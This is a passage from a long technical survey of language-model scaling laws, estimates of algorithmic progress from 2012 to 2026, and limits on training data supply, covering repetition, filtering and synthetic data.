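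By the corrected formula, a network with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take about 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but it would use 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for every token it processed for users. After about 2.5 trillion of those tokens, or 2.5 billion requests of a thousand tokens each, the smaller model would have used less compute in total.

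*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added the cost of running a model to the formula and found that developers expecting about a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. Across 47 models trained with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, quality kept improving as the ratio rose. But formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes.

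*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls models designed this way inference-optimal, inference being the use of a trained model.

This practice changes how to read the doubling test. For the network with 35 billion parameters, doubling the size would lower the loss nearly twice as much as doubling the data, which suggests that the model is too small, even though its developer would have made it small on purpose. The practice also increases the demand for text, since this network needs 2.6 times as many tokens as Chinchilla to reach the same loss.

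### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts tokens regardless of content, so a page from a textbook and a page of advertising contribute equally to D if they have the same length. Text quality can also change the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Bi and colleagues, cited by both Besiroglu and colleagues and Pearce and Song, found that with cleaner text, a larger share should go to parameters.

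The loss formula also assumes that nearly all the text is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that made less than one pass through their data, and they left repeated passes for later research. A laboratory with one trillion tokens can process them four times, but setting D, the number of training tokens, to 4 trillion assumes that the model learns as much from the fourth pass as from the first. The data term therefore doesn't distinguish too little text from too few training steps, which become separate problems once new text runs out.

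The formula has no term for new methods. The experiments used one network design and one training procedure for each combination of parameters and tokens, so the constants describe those methods, and a better method would change them. A method that halved B, for example, would lower the loss as much as training on 6.6 times the text, at the corrected β. The formula can show whether more parameters or more tokens would help more with the methods of 2022, but not how quickly those methods improve.

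## 2020–2026: estimates of algorithmic progress

A scaling law describes one set of methods. To measure how fast methods improve, researchers compare models from different years and calculate how much less training compute the newer methods need to reach the same performance.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, compared with an old method. For batch normalisation in Google's Inception network, the gain was about 2.3, ignoring the extra arithmetic in each update.

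To combine such gains with the growth in training compute, forecasters multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency,

where efficiency is the gain over some earlier method. If a laboratory doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. With the old methods, it would have needed six times the FLOP to train an equally good model.

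Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) counts savings from better training data as well as better algorithms, so it uses the term "software progress". Most estimates cannot separate the two sources of savings.

The comparison works only if both methods can reach the target. Sometimes the old method stops improving before it gets there, and no amount of compute would be enough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain is then undefined.

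### Estimates for image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI published an early estimate in 2020. They took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as a fixed target and looked for later networks that reached it with less training compute. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed fell 44-fold, from AlexNet's 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

This method needs few assumptions, but it measures progress at only one level of accuracy. By 2019 researchers were aiming for much higher accuracy, so they may not have found the least compute needed to match AlexNet.

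In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI fitted a scaling law to published ImageNet results to separate the contributions of compute, data and algorithms to the improvement. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 8. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much as the growth in compute.

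### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most cited figure for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. In their scaling law, each parameter and training token counts for more in later years, at a rate estimated by the fit. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew just under threefold a year.

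Over the whole period, better methods produced a gain of about 22,000 times, while training compute grew about 10 million times. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about 62% of the growth in effective compute and better methods for 38%.

With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Results also varied widely across the dozens of other formulas Ho and colleagues tried.

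Parker Whitfill, another researcher, identified a more basic problem with the study, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and the fit does not show how much each contributed to a large model's lead. Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. According to Epoch AI, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

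### Faster estimates from newer models

Benchmarks are hard to compare over several years because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and other colleagues placed the results of many benchmarks on one scale of capability. Using their main method, they estimated that efficiency grew by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. An ordinary regression gave a factor of 20, and a direct comparison of models gave 10, with individual estimates from 2 to 400.

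MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) appeared in the same month. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed for a level of capability that some model has already reached. The calculation covers models from 2023 to 2025 and has three steps:

1. Choose a capability level on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score published by the company Artificial Analysis.
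2. Find the models that reached this level with less training compute than any model before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. Its slope gives the yearly gain.
3. Repeat this for other levels and combine the slopes.

The median slope corresponds to a 16-fold gain per year. An average using weights that MIRI chose by judgement gives about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

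Each trend line passes through only a few models, so a single pair can distort the result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of more than 200 million (5¹²) in a year.

Some of the measured gain also depends on compute that the estimates leave out. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, but this method required BERT to be trained first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known capability, but gives little indication of how much a laboratory would need to reach a new one.

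Comparing two models gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI compared this difference with how much MMLU scores rose as earlier GPT models used more compute, and estimated an algorithmic gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

| Estimate | Basis | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
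|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Compute for AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Performance of language models | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, cheapest models | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Length of tasks that models complete | 3 | 2–40 |

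The ranges are not all of the same kind. MIRI's, for example, is an 80% interval for its forecast rather than for the slopes.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures that seem to agree more closely: the eight-month halving time, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4 times a year, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from the prices of open models. The agreement only weakly supports any one number, because the prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined the price-based estimate with three estimates for training to get about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

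In early 2026, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress was a factor of 10 a year, including post-training. His 80% interval was 2 to 50, and he said his answer might change from day to day.

### The share due to compute

Training compute and efficiency multiply, so their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of e, the share of growth in effective compute that comes from compute is

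log c ÷ (log c + log e).

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, and compute accounted for 59% of that growth on a log scale (log 5 ÷ log 15).

| Growth in efficiency per year | Share due to compute |
|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 100% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 59% |
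| 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 50 | 29% |

Compute accounts for more than half of the combined progress if better methods bring a 3-fold gain each year, and less than half if they bring a 6-fold gain. Both figures are central estimates, so the evidence does not settle whether compute or better methods contributed more. Even if better methods brought a 50-fold gain each year, compute would account for more than a quarter.

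Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. They estimated that better methods accounted for 46% of the growth in that length and compute for the other 54%.

These shares measure contributions to past growth and do not identify the bottleneck. A company can raise its training compute by buying more chips, while a better method may take years to find. Compute could therefore account for most of the growth even in a period when a better method would have helped more. The split also rests on the assumption that the two factors are independent, so that efficiency would have grown just as fast had nobody bought more chips.

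### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a network and measure the effect. They replaced individual components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
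|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalising operation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Each gain is less than twofold, and the improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Replacing one component at a time can therefore exaggerate its importance, because the older component might not suit the newer parts around it. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might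 run worse than it did in the Model T.

They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that many language models used before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Including other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total reduction in compute to about 76-fold. The 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold reduction, nearly 300 times as large.

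### Gains that grow with compute

The ablations used very little compute, about 10¹⁵ FLOP at the chosen loss. To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model can reach on this text. A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with the older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

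If two designs have the same exponent, one always needs the same multiple of the other's compute. This was nearly true of the two Transformers, so the improvements made since 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM's smaller exponent means that it falls further behind as compute grows. To match a Transformer that receives ten times as much compute, it needs

10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 24

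times as much. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its gain grows with the compute used. Gundlach and colleagues identified the change from Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's as another. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger ones.

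Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| The scale-independent improvements together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

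The total corresponds to growth of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. It is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, errors in the exponents or many small improvements could explain the difference.

These results explain why progress looks slow at small scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years. A laboratory with a thousandth of the leaders' compute can use the same published methods but gains less from them.

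Under these results, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. Suppose that a company trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year and discovers nothing new. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. Much of what the 2024 study measured as a steady stream of better methods could therefore have come from training Transformers with more compute.

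Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much slower progress would have been without the growth in compute. It uses an earlier version of the results, in which efficiency had grown 21,400-fold by 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have grown 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

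Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar view a few months before Gundlach and colleagues, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). They report a combined gain of about 3.5 from three improvements in a network of 165 million parameters. One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the FLOP count, so the saving in arithmetic may be smaller. They give a gain of 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale.

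Another of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem, and saw little benefit. It became useful when models grew. A method can therefore look unimportant until researchers have enough computing power to test it at scale.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

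Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, using eight V100 GPUs for three days, and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. The gap between the two exponents determines most of the estimated total gain. When the researchers changed this gap by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size at the scale of modern models.

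The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to choose settings for large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

The figure for Chinchilla's split assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. OpenAI did not do so for GPT-3, so the real saving for that model was smaller. At GPT-3's training compute, the rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and the paper's loss formula gives Chinchilla's split an 11-fold advantage over that choice. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which reduces the advantage to about 3-fold under the same formula and about 1.7-fold with the corrected constants.

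Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than Gundlach and colleagues accounted for. They gave mixture-of-experts models a fixed 2× gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. The gain grows with compute in both studies, though they disagree on its size.

Scale-dependent methods cannot explain all recent progress either. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. The experiments also measured only the loss on text, so they left out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. By one estimate, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Nobody has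 published a curve showing how that gain changes with scale.

Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithmic progress was about 1.6× a year with model size and data held fixed. This is well below most other estimates for language models, but it excludes better data and the extra gains from scale.

### How companies may measure their progress

The scale dependence of efficiency gains matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without additional hardware. Forecasters often judge whether this could happen by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. If past efficiency gains depended on rising compute, they overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

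Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their own recent methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, according to their scaling curve, so the company reports a gain of about threefold.

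Part of this gain comes from the larger training run. To remove that part, Davidson would test the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. In his example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Also, both sets of methods include older scale-dependent methods, such as the Transformer, so their effect cancels out.

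The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured provide a rough check. If a new method's advantage over its predecessor grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, a threefold increase in compute would inflate the method's measured gain by a factor of about 1.5, and a thousandfold increase by a factor of about 15.

Davidson's argument therefore holds for comparisons over a year or less, but not for estimates that compare 2023 models with 2012 models. It also depends on his guess about what companies do. He asks them to publish figures for new methods at the old scale, which would show how large the correction is.

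Forethought adds that fixed compute might not slow progress as much as past progress would imply. Methods that had no benefit at smaller scales, and that researchers have therefore not explored, could become useful in very large training runs. If so, an estimate of future progress based on the past rate of discovery could be too high or too low.

### Sutton and Hooker

The disagreement over these estimates is part of an older one about whether compute or ideas drive progress. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods using growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers made early gains by building their own understanding of the problem into their programs, but programs based on search and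 learning overtook these as computation became cheaper.

In her 2026 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, who had proposed the idea of the hardware lottery, argued that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, so adding compute no longer reliably produces better models. Newer small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, and she thought the emphasis on scaling had drawn attention away from other ways to improve models.

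The scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support Sutton, because the most valuable change they found was a general method that makes better use of extra compute, while small refinements added little. But compute alone would have been a poor substitute for that method, since by their extrapolation a laboratory still using the LSTM would have needed more than 3,000 times as much compute to match the Transformers of 2023.

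Hooker's comparison of small and large models is strong evidence that parameter counts predict performance poorly, but weaker evidence that compute matters less. For example, gpt-oss-20b has far fewer parameters than GPT-3 and performs much better, but it took about as much compute to train. A small model may also have learned from a larger one whose compute is not counted in the small model's total.

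The two positions also concern different goals. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the compute needed to match GPT-3 falls by a factor of about 240 in five years, and a group with modest resources can train a model that matches it. Over the same five years, the compute used for frontier language models grew about 3,000-fold, because companies used the better methods to train more capable models rather than to save money.

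## 2022–2026: data supply and data quality

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under Chinchilla's rule, a laboratory that raises its compute fivefold should train on about 2.2 times as much text, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at only 3% a year. If both trends continue, developers will run out of new text.

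### How much text is there?

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The distinction soon proved less important than it had seemed, because carefully filtered web pages produced better models than hand-curated collections did. Sevilla said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the group had become a bit more optimistic because broader kinds of data might be useful enough to keep up the pace of scaling.

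Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, revised the forecast. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the length of an average page, about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that makes

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They believed that only 10% to 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, was good enough to train on. But they also estimated that training on the same text several times was equivalent to having three to five times as much new text. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving about 400 trillion tokens.

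The largest datasets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-trillion-token dataset would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast for using the whole stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

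If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would reach that level in 2028. But Grok 4's run was still the largest known in September 2026. If training compute now grows only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as sales of AI chips, the largest runs won't reach that level until 2031, and a chip shortage will have delayed the point at which text runs short.

Training smaller models for longer has the opposite effect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, taken from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a model with 670 billion parameters would need the whole stock of 400 trillion tokens, and training it would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only about three times as much as Grok 4. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that frontier models train on tens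 to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If the upper end is right, some companies are already close to using the whole stock.

Other sources of human text are private or expensive. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would delay the exhaustion of the training text supply by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of it. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

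### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how well repeated text substitutes for new text in training. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes through their data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass through 178 billion unique tokens.

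They extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15)),

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The 15 comes from fitting the formula to their experiments. It gives the following values:

| Passes through the text | Worth as much as this multiple of new text |
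|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. Training on it 40 times takes ten times as much compute as training on it four times, but is worth only four times as much. Repeating text uses compute to make up for missing data, as distorting the digit images did in 2003, but repetition stops helping long before compute stops growing.

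With a fixed amount of text, extra compute should go to more passes over the text rather than more parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule suggests reached a lower loss than one that followed the rule, because its smaller size left enough compute for more passes.

The formula does not account for the harm that extra passes can do. In some runs, such as one with 44 passes, the loss on new text began to rise partway through training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated data faster than dense ones, so the limit of about four passes may be too high for them.

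Repetition also makes small experiments misleading, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out. Suppose a developer has a billion tokens of textbooks and wants them to make up a tenth of the training text. In a trial run on 10 billion tokens, the model sees the textbooks once. In the full run on a trillion tokens, it sees them 100 times, so a mixture that looked good in the trial may be harmful.

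Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into the training text could double the effective amount of data, even when models were tested only on ordinary language.

### Unlimited compute and a fixed dataset

Kim and colleagues studied an extreme data shortage by looking for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard settings, making the model larger soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes over the data for each.

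Much of the problem came from one setting, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. A parameter stays large only if the data keep increasing it, which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns. Developers commonly use a value of 0.1, following GPT-3, whose training made less than one pass through most of its data. Kim and colleagues found that a value about 30 times higher was best for their larger models. With the higher weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

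Averaging the predictions of several models worked better still. Three models with 300 million parameters each, trained from different starting points, did better than the limit for a single model of any size. Cireşan had used such committees to read digits in 2011. Kim and colleagues estimated that larger committees of larger models could match the best result of the standard method with 5.17 times less data. They also trained one small model to imitate a committee of eight. It kept 83% of the committee's advantage, so users would not have to run all eight models.

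The factor of 5.17 compares the limits of fitted curves, not two finished models, and a frontier dataset is tens of thousands of times larger than 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more data, but this is an extrapolation. Even so, the experiments show that the usual training settings, which suit a shortage of compute, waste data when data are the scarcer input. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) goes further and calls compute effectively unbounded and data the true limit, but this ignores the price of compute.

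### When should developers filter the web?

Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. According to Mohri and colleagues, the heavily filtered collection DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, taken from 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That is less than a fifth of the 20 trillion tokens that Chinchilla's rule requires for a model with a trillion parameters.

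Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering was necessary. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of several sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, with as many passes over the data as seemed useful. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample.

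These models could learn from deliberately damaged text. The group added documents with their words in random order, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a large model can learn that the two are connected, while a small model has no spare parameters for such text.

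They predicted that, for the whole of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would start to beat one standard filter, RefinedWeb, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is about 2,000 times the estimated training compute for Grok 4, so developers still have good reason to filter. Their experiments used only dense models. For mixture-of-experts models, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that training once on unfiltered text was better than repeating strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter was probably better than either.

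*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite result for German models with 350 million parameters, which performed better after 3.6 passes through 28 billion carefully selected tokens than after one pass through 100 billion random ones. The findings are compatible, because these models were small and were trained for fewer than four passes. The best filter depends on how much compute a developer has, so text that is too poor for one training run can be useful in a larger one.

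### Better data or better models?

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separates improvements in public datasets from improvements in model recipes, which include the network's design, starting parameters, update rule and learning-rate schedule. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered selection of web text.

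Researchers trained models with different combinations of training recipe and dataset, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. They compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because models that had learned from different texts could not be compared by loss. From these scores they calculated the compute-equivalent gains of the newer datasets and recipes over those of 2019.

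| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The total gain from better data and better recipes is calculated from the yearly rate. The gain from better data was 3.24 times the gain from better recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

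Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Their compute figures suggest more overlap, because independent gains would multiply to about 44, three times the joint gain.

The comparison leaves out the two largest algorithmic gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from recurrent networks came before the starting point. Patel and Han also optimized the split between parameters and tokens for every combination, so the 2019 recipe benefited from a 2022 discovery. The 3.7-fold gain therefore covers only the smaller refinements made since GPT-2.

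The models were also small. Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much training compute as the largest of them. The filtering experiments suggest that careful selection matters most for small models. The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests favor knowledge of ordinary English web text. A test of medical knowledge might have reversed the order.

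All but a few of the datasets are selections from the same web archive. The experiment did not cover synthetic data or text that companies pay experts to write, so it cannot show whether the gains will continue once developers have found the best selection.

Patel and Han themselves thought that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at fixed compute cannot measure. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) gives several examples. In large models, attention scores can grow until training becomes unstable. Normalising the queries and keys prevents this but hardly changes the loss of a small model. Mixture-of-experts designs have allowed models with about 10 trillion parameters, whereas the largest dense models have hundreds of billions.

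### How better data counts as better algorithms

Most estimates of algorithmic progress cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. When a newer model needs less compute partly because it was trained on better text, the estimates include that part of the saving in algorithmic progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attempts a split for nanochat, a small model that Karpathy trained for about $73. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, although GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The author's guess at what made up the 600-fold saving is

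6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Excluding the hardware and the faster code, data account for 56% of the remaining gain on a logarithmic scale, not far from the two-thirds in Patel and Han's experiment. The agreement is weak support, because the author chose the four factors partly to match the known total.

The share credited to data also depends on how researchers measure performance. A model trained mainly on educational text may score much higher on exam questions but predict ordinary web pages no better. Estimates based on benchmarks will therefore usually include a larger contribution from data than estimates based on the loss on general text, such as Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain.

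Forecasts depend on whether the measured "algorithmic" progress came from better algorithms or better data. Anyone who knows a better algorithm can reuse it for free on any text, whereas better filtering draws on a limited stock of text, and experts must be paid for each new text they write. If much of the progress came from data, it could slow down when growth in the supply of useful text does, even if researchers keep inventing new methods at the same rate.

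### Turning compute into data

A language model can also produce its own training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is about 36 trillion words a year, close to the researchers' estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Models can therefore produce enough text, but when they train repeatedly on their own unchecked output, it becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

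Synthetic data work best when a computer can check them. Reinforcement learning uses such checks in four steps:

1. A developer supplies a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics exercise or a programming task with tests.
2. The model generates many attempts at a solution.
3. A program checks each attempt.
4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

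*The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which the developer pays for compute and gets worked solutions that nobody had to write. It gives the number of attempts as hundreds to thousands per problem.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 500 attempts will produce about five correct solutions. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance that any of the 500 will be correct is only 1 in 2,000, and the model will probably learn nothing. Developers therefore first train models on solutions by human experts, so that the models can solve harder problems at least some of the time.

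Games are the clearest success, because a program can use the rules to check the result perfectly. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. It is much harder to write a program that recognises good legal advice or a well-run company.

People still have to build the tasks and the checks. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories. One of the company's projects trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, and the tasks have to come from the very few experts in such attacks. McIntyre warned that companies that rush to produce environments will "just produce slop".

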